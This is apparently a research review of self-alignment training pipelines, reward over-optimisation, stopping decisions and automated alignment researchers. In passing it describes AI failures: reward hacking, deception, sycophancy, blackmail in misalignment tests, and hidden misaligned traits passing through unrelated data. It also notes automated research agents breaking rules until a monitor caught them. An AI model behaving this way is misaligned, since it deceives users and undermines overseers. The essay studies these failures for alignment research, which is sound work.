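Sun and colleagues argue that a model can inherit human supervision from the models it learns from. The chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna learned from the outputs of Text-Davinci-003 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with extensive human supervision. Alpaca and Vicuna therefore "indirectly inherit the dependence" on that supervision. Sun and colleagues call their own method alignment "from scratch" because it starts from LLaMA-65b and does not need an aligned model.

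The claim holds for nearly all of their training data. LLaMA-65b generated the answers used for principle engraving before it had any post-training. The exception is the identity examples adapted from Vicuna, which are equal in number to about 0.4% of those answers.

The demonstrations contain a less obvious exception. The demonstration about the president opens with "As an AI language model" and gives September 2021 as the assistant's knowledge cutoff. ChatGPT often used that opening at the time and gave the same date, so Sun and colleagues probably borrowed the wording. People can pass on an earlier model's habits by imitating it, even if no data from that model enters the pipeline.

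The principles also rely on what LLaMA learned from human text. The ethics principle lists no immoral topics, so LLaMA can apply it only because people have written so much about what they consider immoral. "From scratch" is therefore a fair description if it means without an aligned model or large sets of preference labels, but the model's values did not come from the 16 principles alone.

### Training data generated entirely by post-trained models

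Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) object in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* that Self-Rewarding still needs human data. In their alternative, Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), a single model takes on a persona, writes one prompt as that persona, writes two answers and picks the one it prefers. The personas come from Persona Hub, a collection that other researchers built automatically from web data.

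SAO uses Gemma-2-9B-it or Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both post-trained chat models, for all of this. It raised Gemma's win rate from 38.1% to 66.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The training text is synthetic, as claimed, but the preferences used to select it come from Google's earlier training of Gemma.

Yin and colleagues showed how much this taste matters by training Gemma on four versions of the data, varying which model wrote the answers and which one judged them. A different grader evaluated the results, so Gemma's untrained score is slightly higher here. One column gives the ordinary win rate, and the other adjusts it for answer length.

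| Answers written by | Answers judged by | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 74.1% | 70.3% |
| Llama | Gemma | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma | Llama | 34.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama | Llama | 34.4% | 59.3% |

Changing the judge lowered the win rate by about 40 points, while changing the writer made little difference. Removing any one of the four written judging criteria lowered it by less than 1.5 points, but the criteria may overlap, so they could still matter as a group.

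Differences in judging ability can't explain all of these results, although Gemma may be a better judge than Llama. GPT-4o is more capable than Gemma, yet the win rate was only 52.8% when GPT-4o was the judge. Yin and colleagues also scored the chosen answers for qualities such as correctness and clarity. Gemma's choices averaged 9.58 out of 10, and GPT-4o's averaged 9.52. Such a small difference could hardly explain a 21-point gap in win rate.

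Some of the difference probably comes from a preference for length, since adjusting for length shrinks the gap between the Gemma and Llama judges from 40 points to 12. If so, SAO amplified a preference that Gemma already had and that the graders share.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes the seeds and personas too. It gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model has seen this marker before a question many times in training, so it continues by writing a question. The pipeline then prompts the model to answer it. Xu and colleagues collected 4 million instructions and answers from Llama-3-Instruct this way.

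The questions look like a sample of what people ask chatbots. More than half seek information, and others ask for creative writing, advice, plans or help with mathematics. Less than 1% of the data is potentially harmful. Nobody on the Magpie project chose these proportions, which presumably reflect the data Meta used to train Llama-3-Instruct. Xu and colleagues put that data at more than 10 million examples.

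Developers often train a chat model only on its answers and not on the users' questions. Magpie still works on such models, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the models retain an "implicit memorization" of the questions. If this is right, Magpie recovers an approximate copy of earlier developers' seeds. Xu and colleagues say they wanted to extract alignment data that companies keep private. The word "nothing" in the paper's subtitle describes only the prompt, since the model already contains the results of a large alignment project.

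A base model trained on some of this data outperformed Meta's official Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2. One team's alignment work can therefore transfer quite effectively to another model without the original labels.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers could try to limit inheritance by reading a helper model's output and removing anything they don't want. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where this fails. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In another experiment, a model fine-tuned on numbers from a misaligned model gave some misaligned answers.

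The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers reflect small changes in the teacher's parameters rather than a general message about owls, and that a student with the same starting parameters makes similar changes when it learns to predict the numbers. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if a teacher and student start with the same parameters, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

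Some of the pipelines meet the conditions for this effect. Constitutional AI trains a pretrained model on text from an assistant that Anthropic had probably built on the same model. Xu and colleagues generated one of the Magpie datasets with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used it to train the base version of that model. Self-Rewarding is less exposed. Its prompts come from Llama 2-Chat, which shares a base with the trained model, but training does not teach the model to predict them. None of these teams tested for hidden traits. The owl experiment used a strong, artificial preference, so ordinary traits may transfer more weakly.

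### Drawing labels from a base model

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, avoid post-trained models and human labels in training. They take a base model and a set of questions, then search for the answers that fit together best according to the model. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, they try to maximise

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)-I(D).$$

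The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the base model can guess each label after seeing all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as judging both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), usually begins with eight random labels. It then repeats these steps:

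1. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the other labels.
2. Fix any contradictions that this creates.
3. Keep the change if it raises $U(D)$. If it lowers $U(D)$, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search continues.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Marking the claims that favor honesty and correct code as true avoids contradictions and fits a single concept. Marking the other two as true would also avoid contradictions, but the model assigns those labels a lower probability, presumably because of how people use the word "harmless". Changing "harmless" to "harmful" in all four claims should flip the preferred labels.

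The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning Llama base models on labels from different sources. The reference labels are correct answers, except on the Alpaca task, where they are individual people's judgements of which response is more helpful and harmless.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
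| Recognising true answers (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Comparing responses (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On the gender task, five human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so the base model had learned something from human writing that people struggle to detect. On Alpaca, the correct answer was the majority verdict of four people. ICM may have done better than labels from single annotators because what a base model learns about helpfulness combines the views of many writers.

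The Alpaca result may also reflect inherited judgement. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave almost the same accuracy as training on ordinary human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used in post-training may limit how well models like GPT-4o judge helpfulness. The similar accuracy could also be a coincidence.

The researchers then tried the method on a larger scale, using a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They used the labels to train a reward model and then an assistant. On average, this assistant did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from a production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which had presumably been trained on human labels. If so, the evaluation still depended on human judgement.

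ICM fails when a preference is not already prominent in the base model. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs in which only one poem used the word "sun". They asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, because the model does not associate the sun with better poetry. The person would have to state the preference, though a single sentence might be enough.

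Even in the successful runs, people also wrote the question that the labels answer, which for Claude was which output is "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and chose the examples, the base model and the rule about contradictions. Without that rule, the Alpaca run almost always ended with the same label on every pair. Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to write a constitution and check that the model interprets it as intended to use the method for alignment.

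### Where the missing supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ to questions $s_1,\dots,s_n$ as the log probability that the model gives to the whole set:

$$\chi=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(a_i \mid s_i,\ a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}).$$

For example, if a model gives a set of answers a probability of 1 in 1,024, the set's coherence is −10, and a code based on the model's probabilities could describe the set in 10 bits. The most coherent set therefore has the shortest description. ICM is closely related, but it predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

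To find a rule that fits a few labeled examples and also works on new ones, a standard approach penalises rules with long descriptions, because a complicated rule can fit the examples by accident. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this kind, the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring length with the model closest to the process that produces the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. Their experiments are preliminary and do not directly compare their penalty with others.

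On this account, the supervision is "already embedded in the pretrained prior". The search for coherent answers uses no labels, but Qiu and colleagues classify the full training process as semi-supervised because it begins with pretraining.

The theory works best for questions with a correct answer. Questions about values may have no agreed answer for the model to approximate, only a record of what people have written. The most coherent labels will then follow whichever view is easiest to predict from that record, which may be the view of the majority or of people who write a great deal online. The labels could exclude a better-justified minority view because it takes more bits to describe.

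### Whether alignment mainly draws out what pretraining taught

In *LIMA* (2023), researchers at Meta called an early version of this idea the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 curated prompts and answers, mostly from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. Human raters found the fine-tuned model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

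A critical essay, *MetaAI*, argues that this figure overstates the model's performance. Raters preferred LIMA's answer in only 18% of cases and saw no significant difference in another 25%. It estimates that without ties LIMA would win 29% of the time against GPT-4 and 54% against Text-Davinci-003. The safety evidence was also thin. LIMA gave safe answers to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The researchers did not test the other models on these prompts.

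The essay also makes a theoretical objection. A base model can imitate many kinds of writer, including a dishonest one who behaves well until a certain moment. Fine-tuning on a thousand good answers cannot rule out that writer, because an honest writer and a dishonest one could both have produced them. Commenters replied that eliminating bad answers was never part of the hypothesis, and that GPT-4 was a very demanding comparison. Much of the disagreement is about reliability. A small dataset may be enough to make a model usually polite and helpful, but not to make it safe when someone tries to misuse it.

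When Meta's developers built Llama 2-Chat, a smaller set of good demonstrations worked better than millions of examples from other sources, a result they compare to LIMA's. But they also collected 1.4 million human preference comparisons, and their reward models were still improving as the data grew.

Later tests mostly support the part about knowledge and capabilities. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that base and post-trained models chose nearly the same words, apart from stylistic ones such as connecting phrases. They also cite a 2025 finding that, given enough attempts, base models can solve at least as many problems as their post-trained versions. SIGMA's results are also consistent with this, because Qwen became much less likely to blackmail people even though it had no outside source of facts about blackmail.

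But a model can understand a value without acting on it. A base model that has read both medical advice and scam emails can imitate a careful doctor or a scammer, and pretraining doesn't determine which should answer the user. LIMA's curators made that choice with 1,000 examples, and Wen and colleagues made it partly with the words "helpful, harmless, and honest". If pretraining supplies the concepts, people can specify behaviour with far less text, but they still have to choose which concepts the model should act on.

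### A comparison that would isolate inheritance

The most direct test would be to run one pipeline twice, once from a base model and once from a post-trained version of that model, with the same seeds, written specification, judging prompts and amount of training. Researchers would then compare the two final models on questions the specification covers and on questions it does not.

Suppose a specification covers honesty but not whether to recommend seeing a doctor. If both trained models are equally honest but only the one with earlier post-training keeps recommending doctors, it probably inherited that habit from the earlier post-training. If both recommend doctors equally often, the habit may come from pretraining or from the pipeline's own prompts.

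Using a post-trained model throughout would change the writer, the judge and the learner at once. To separate their effects, researchers could use either a base or a post-trained model in each role, which gives $2^3=8$ combinations. Yin and colleagues' experiment with Gemma and Llama covers part of this design. But all of their models were post-trained and the learner was always Gemma, so they compared judgement inherited from two post-trained models and had no run without such an inheritance.

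The main practical difficulty is that base models are worse at following instructions. A base model might do badly in SIGMA because it can't produce a valid rubric, even if its idea of good behaviour is adequate. Researchers could first teach it the required formats with examples that involve few value judgements, such as grading arithmetic, and give the post-trained model the same examples.

Even this design would not remove everything inherited from earlier assistants. Web text from after 2022 contains many conversations with ChatGPT and similar systems, so a recent base model has probably learned some of their habits during pretraining. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a model trained only on older text, but it might be too weak to run a pipeline as demanding as SIGMA.

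## When to stop training and which version to keep

Once a pipeline has a starting model, seeds, a written specification and a judge, it could go on generating data and training indefinitely. Somebody has to decide how much data to generate, when to end a training run, how many rounds to run, and which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to release. If the versions behave differently, choosing which one to keep is also value specification.

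When to stop training and which version to keep are separate decisions. A developer could generate 10,000 examples, train on them twice, repeat the whole cycle three times, and then release the model from the second cycle because the model's answers began to flatter users in the third.

| Pipeline | Amount of data | End of a run | Rounds | Choice between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Researchers set four revisions and one comparison per prompt | One pass in the supervised stage, then settings from an earlier project | One | Crowdworkers compared 24 snapshots |
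| SELF-ALIGN | Researchers stopped at a "satisfactory volume" | Preset stages | One, with an extra stage | Researchers tested the model with and without the extra stage |
| Self-Rewarding | Researchers generated prompts, and tied scores removed some | Claude 2 compared checkpoints | Researchers ran two rounds after supervised fine-tuning | Researchers compared all three models |
| SIGMA | Researchers set eight attempts per scenario and 16 answers per prompt | One pass | One | Researchers reported a fine-tuned version and a reinforcement learning version |

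Models play little part in deciding when to stop training or which version to keep. Claude 2 is the only one that helps to end a run, and the researchers chose it for that role.

### Self-Rewarding's checkpoints and rounds

Yuan and colleagues used early stopping, ending a run when a separate check stopped showing improvement. They saved a checkpoint every 200 training steps, and Claude 2 compared each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with the previous checkpoint's answers.

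This is a coarse check. Each step used 16 examples, so 200 steps covered 3,200. The first round of DPO had 3,964 preference pairs, so a full pass produced only one checkpoint. The second round had 6,942 pairs, which was enough for two.

The comparison is also noisy. Suppose Claude 2 would prefer the newer checkpoint's answers on 52% of all possible prompts. Ignoring ties, the newer checkpoint would still lose on a random set of 253 prompts about a quarter of the time. At 55%, it would lose about 5% of the time. Training could therefore stop because a slightly better checkpoint appeared worse.

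The researchers describe three iterations, but only the second and third models trained on pairs that their predecessors had scored. The table shows results for all three. GPT-4 judged the comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo that produced the win rates, and the last three rows show results on standard tests of science, mathematics and factual questions.

| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model |
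|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

The win rate gives no reason to stop at the third model. It rose by 5.4 points in the first round of self-rewarding and by 5.1 in the second. In direct comparisons, the second model beat the first on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and the third beat the second on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The gains were shrinking slightly, but a fourth round would probably have raised the win rate again.

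On the last three tests, however, each round made the model slightly worse. A developer who cared most about science questions, mathematics or facts would have kept the first model and skipped self-rewarding. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on such tests as roughly similar to the baseline and point out that the seed prompts had little to do with these skills. Some of the decline may be noise, and the third model still did better than the original base model on mathematics and facts. But the best version depends on which tests the researchers chose.

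Claude 2 was at least outside the training loop, since it neither wrote nor graded the training data. But it may still share some of the judge's biases. If both favor long answers, answers that keep getting longer will pass the check, and these got longer in every round.

### Choosing among SIGMA's versions

Zhang and colleagues ran one round of training, with one pass through the data, and left further rounds to future work. They still produced several models that a developer could reasonably release. The next table shows supervised versions trained with different numbers of attempts at building task pairs from each scenario. Lower scores are better for harmful tasks, misalignment and power-seeking. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model ended with the correct answer after a user objected.

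| Attempts per scenario | AgentHarm, harmful | AgentHarm, benign | Agentic Misalignment | Power-seeking | Correct after objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 75.7 | 9.8% | 18.4% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 16.3 | 73.0 | 1.1% | 17.1% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 79.1 | 3.3% | 17.1% | 87.0% |
| 8 | 14.8 | 76.7 | 3.8% | 19.7% | 86.3% |

No version is best on all five measures. Someone worried mainly about blackmail would keep the version with two attempts, while someone who wanted a useful agent would probably keep the one with four. Zhang and colleagues' main results use the version with eight attempts, the full dataset. It leads on only one measure, which suggests they did not pick the version with the most flattering scores. Many of the differences are also small enough to be noise.

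The trade-off between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is clearer. The fine-tuned version had a lower misalignment rate (3.8% against 9.0%) but lost about three points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while the reinforcement learning version lost one. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on the final answers and put no direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may make the reasoning easier to monitor for signs of misbehaviour. A developer who relies on such monitoring might accept the higher misalignment rate.

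### Repairs as stopping decisions

Researchers who preset the number of training stages can still add another if they dislike the result. In preliminary tests of SELF-ALIGN, Sun and colleagues found that the model's answers were too short and that it sometimes recited Wikipedia passages without addressing the question, so they added a fourth stage, which they call verbose cloning.

For this stage they wrote a prompt that encourages long, detailed answers. The model from the third stage answered the synthetic questions with this prompt in its context, and the base model learned from those answers by context distillation, the same way it had learned the principles.

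They justified the extra stage, which was meant to lengthen answers, by saying that users typically expect more comprehensive ones. They made this judgement about what people want after seeing the model's behaviour. If they had preferred brief answers, they could have stopped after the third stage. Yuan and colleagues also saw answers lengthen in their own experiment, but they treated this as a possible flaw and listed it as something to investigate.

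Constitutional AI used much more human judgement to compare versions. Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the better response at each turn. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of models at different sizes and stages of training. They used the comparisons to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and plotted how each model's score changed during training. The evaluation therefore relied on thousands of human judgements about harmlessness, even though the training data had no human labels for harmful outputs.

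The instruction for workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers affected which snapshots looked best. For comparison, Bai and colleagues also trained a model with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and its harmlessness score fell late in training. They suspect the model was becoming more evasive, which the workers were now marking down.

Another measure gave the opposite result. The researchers had trained a separate model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successfully someone had got harmful content out of an assistant. On 64 held-out prompts, it rated the same kind of model as progressively less harmful during training. A developer using this score would keep the last snapshot, while one using the crowdworkers' comparisons would keep an earlier one. More training data would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about whether evasion is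 a fault.

### Why a reward cannot reveal its own over-optimisation

Bai and colleagues blamed the preachy replies on training for too long. Such replies are a case of over-optimisation, in which a model's score keeps rising while its real quality falls. Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by replacing people with a large reward model and treating its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded the true reward throughout.

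One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence measures how far this moves the distribution of answers from the starting model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new distribution, where $\pi$ gives the new probabilities and $\pi_0$ the old ones. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward closely follows

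$$R(d)=d\,(a-bd),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.1$, the curve looks like this:

| $d$ | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1.88 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at $d=5$ and falls back to its starting value at $d=10$, while the proxy score rises throughout. These values make the arithmetic easy but are well beyond the range of the data. Reaching $d=5$ would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000, which gives a $d$ of about 3.2.

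The answers are equally good at $d=2.5$ and $d=7.5$, but the proxy score is higher at 7.5. Someone who watched only the proxy score would continue training past the peak in answer quality without seeing anything wrong.

No rule based only on the proxy scores can fix this. Two pipelines could have identical prompts, answers and proxy scores, yet people might agree with the proxy at every point in the first, while their opinions follow the curve above in the second. Training should then continue in the first pipeline and stop at $d=5$ in the second. Any rule that uses only the proxy scores will stop both at the same point, so it must be wrong about at least one. Telling them apart requires information from outside the loop, such as human comparisons, test results or another model's judgement.

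This information is still needed when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty made the true reward level off earlier but did not improve the reward available at a given distance from the starting model. They compare its effect to early stopping, but warn that the result may depend on their training settings. Whoever sets the penalty's strength is therefore partly deciding when to stop.

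*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in the family of methods that includes DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the true reward, the curve has the same form, $d(a-b\log d)$, as the one Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Self-Rewarding trains with DPO, so its rising scores are not evidence that it avoids over-optimisation.

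### How much optimisation the data can support

More preference data makes a proxy more accurate, which should allow more optimisation before quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimated how much more. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

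$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and may lower the true reward. The logarithm grows so slowly that, with $p=1$, collecting 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raises the ceiling by only a little over a third, from about $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

Their experiments followed this pattern. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from its labels. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of $M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that run barely distinguishes the two. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1%. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by trying different values of $n$ and looking up the true reward, which a developer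 would not have.

The trend also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. This is encouraging for pipelines with unreliable judges, but only if the judges' mistakes are random. If a judge consistently prefers flattery, extra labels train the proxy to match that preference more exactly, and even a million comparisons may add no information about what the developers want.

### What happens over repeated rounds

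Repeating a pipeline increases the total optimisation, even if each round is mild. Suppose a model writes four answers to each prompt, a fixed judge picks the best, and training reproduces the chosen answers perfectly. In the second round, the best of four new answers is effectively the best of 16 answers from the original model. After $T$ rounds, the chosen answer is effectively the best of $4^T$.

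With $a=1$ and $b=0.1$, the true reward would peak at about round 19 and return to its starting level at about round 73. With a worse proxy ($b=0.25$), it would peak at about round 4 and return to its starting level by about round 12. These numbers are only illustrations, because real pipelines reproduce the selected answers imperfectly and Self-Rewarding's judge changes each round. Still, they show why three successful rounds are weak evidence that a tenth round would succeed.

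Yuan and colleagues expect Self-Rewarding's improvement to level off in realistic settings, but they did not run enough rounds to see it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Self-Rewarding and two follow-up experiments from 2025 improved quickly at first and then reached a plateau. This overstates the evidence in the case of Self-Rewarding, whose win rate rose by nearly the same amount each round. The paper also describes several methods from 2025 that try to keep a model's judgements more consistent or reliable as the rounds continue, which suggests that other researchers had found those judgements unstable.

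Their own contribution is a theory of why the early rounds work, in which the starting model's influence decays exponentially with the number of rounds. This result is narrower than it sounds. Read broadly, it would be surprising, given how much evidence there is that starting models pass on their habits.

In the theory, the model's reward for an answer is the log probability that it already gives to that answer. There is no rubric and no written principle. An answer is "optimal" if the current model considers it the most likely one. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

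$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{-(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=1+\sqrt{nc},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average of one divided by the probability of its favourite answer, so a model that always gives its favourite a probability of 25% has $\kappa_0=4$. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its favourite answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log probability between a favourite and its closest rival.

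Only the second term in the brackets decays. The proof assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero, that the penalty for changing the model is weak enough, and that the family of models contains the ideal solution to each training problem.

The decay can be slow for answers of ordinary length. If the favourite answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With that value for $c$ and the 6,942 pairs from Self-Rewarding's last round, each extra round would shrink the second term by only about 16%.

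Because the definition of $c$ covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, and the term that decays is never larger than the one that remains. For a given $c$, extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. A very unsure starting model makes $c$ small, which leaves a large error that extra rounds don't remove.

More importantly, the theory describes how confident the model becomes, not which answer it becomes confident in. Training with a drift penalty adds the difference between two answers' rewards, divided by $\beta$, to the model's log odds of giving one answer over the other. When the reward is the model's own log probability and $\beta=1$, each round doubles the log odds. A model that starts by giving one dose of a painkiller 60% of the time and another 40% would give the first dose 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

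A model that started with the percentages reversed would become equally sure of the other dose. The process removes the starting model's uncertainty, but the model's original preference determines which answer it settles on. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim at any external preference. They also describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but that does not follow from a proof that the model becomes more confident in its favourite answers.

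### Automatic stopping rules

Yang and colleagues want self-improving systems to evaluate themselves continuously, because fixed benchmarks go out of date and human evaluation is too slow. Software can end a training run without a person watching, but defining a good criterion for stopping is difficult.

The two 2026 theories each suggest a formula. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with $\log(pM)$. A program can count the comparisons, but someone has to estimate $p$ and, in a self-aligning pipeline, check that the judge's labels reflect what the developers want. Fu and colleagues give a minimum number of rounds proportional to $\log(c\kappa_0)$. Since $c\kappa_0$ is never more than 1, this logarithm is never positive, so any number of rounds meets the minimum. Their theory also gives no maximum.

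A rule that stops training when the model's answers no longer change would be easy to automate, but it would also stop training if the model had settled on a wrong answer, such as an incorrect dose. An outside checker can catch that mistake if it can recognise the right answer. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 as the outside checker, and people chose the checker, the validation prompts and the instructions for comparing answers.

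Outside checks become less reliable as developers reuse them, because picking the highest-scoring checkpoint is a form of optimisation. If 24 checkpoints are equally good and each has a test score with a standard error of 3 points, the highest scorer will on average look about 6 points better than it is. Developers can still use the test to choose a checkpoint, but they need a held-out benchmark to measure how good it is. Yuan and colleagues used 253 validation prompts to decide when to stop and a separate set of 256 test prompts to compare the finished models.

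## Automated researchers that choose the training method

In the pipelines described so far, people designed the training method and a model carried out parts of it. Anthropic has tested agents that choose the method themselves. An agent is a language model that works through a long task with tools, such as web search and a computer that runs its code. These agents make many of a pipeline's design choices, including what data to generate, which loss to minimise and what to try next, but people still choose the score that the agent tries to raise.

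Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested such agents, which they call automated alignment researchers (AARs), on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. They published the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in August 2026.

### How a run works

Each run tries to reduce one failure in one small model. Four "librarian" agents first search the web and write a survey of published methods, with enough detail to reproduce each one. Five AARs, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel and repeat these steps:

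1. The AAR reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searches for more papers and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It writes the code for its top choice and describes the method in a short paper, before there are any results.
3. A monitor, also a Claude model, reads the code and blocks any method that breaks the rules.
4. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
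5. A separate program tests the trained model and returns its scores.
6. The AAR posts the scores and code to a forum that the other four can read.

A run ends after 48 hours or when the scores reach a plateau. The ten main runs produced between 44 and 221 attempts each.

In one method for reducing sycophancy, designed by an AAR, the small model answers a question and gets a templated reply that says "Are you sure?" and suggests a different answer. The small model then writes two continuations under different instructions, one that keeps to its first answer and one that gives in. DPO trains it to prefer the continuation that keeps to the first answer, and nobody has to label the pairs.

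Some runs in this study and in an earlier Anthropic study broke the rules, and the researchers caught them and excluded their results.

### Results on ten failures

For each failure, the table shows how far the best method moved the small model from its starting score towards a perfect score, combined across several benchmarks.

| Failure | What counts as the failure | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
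| Deception | Stating something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following an instruction hidden in data or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information where it should not | 57% |
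| Power seeking | Acting covertly or harmfully for a gratuitous advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the starting model on a held-out benchmark that no AAR had seen. The researchers then used the held-out scores to pick one of the leading methods for each failure and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gains persisted. The methods also reduced the failures in almost all tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge grades the conversation.

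The audits give less support to the ranking of methods near the top of a leaderboard. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer, the starting model scored 7.5, a mid-leaderboard method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. On prompt injection, the three scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these failures, so they cannot tell whether the benefit had levelled off, as it would under mild over-optimisation, or was still growing slowly.

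The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea but could not revise it after seeing a score. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours of searching on average to do so. Its score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, makes the method look better than it is.

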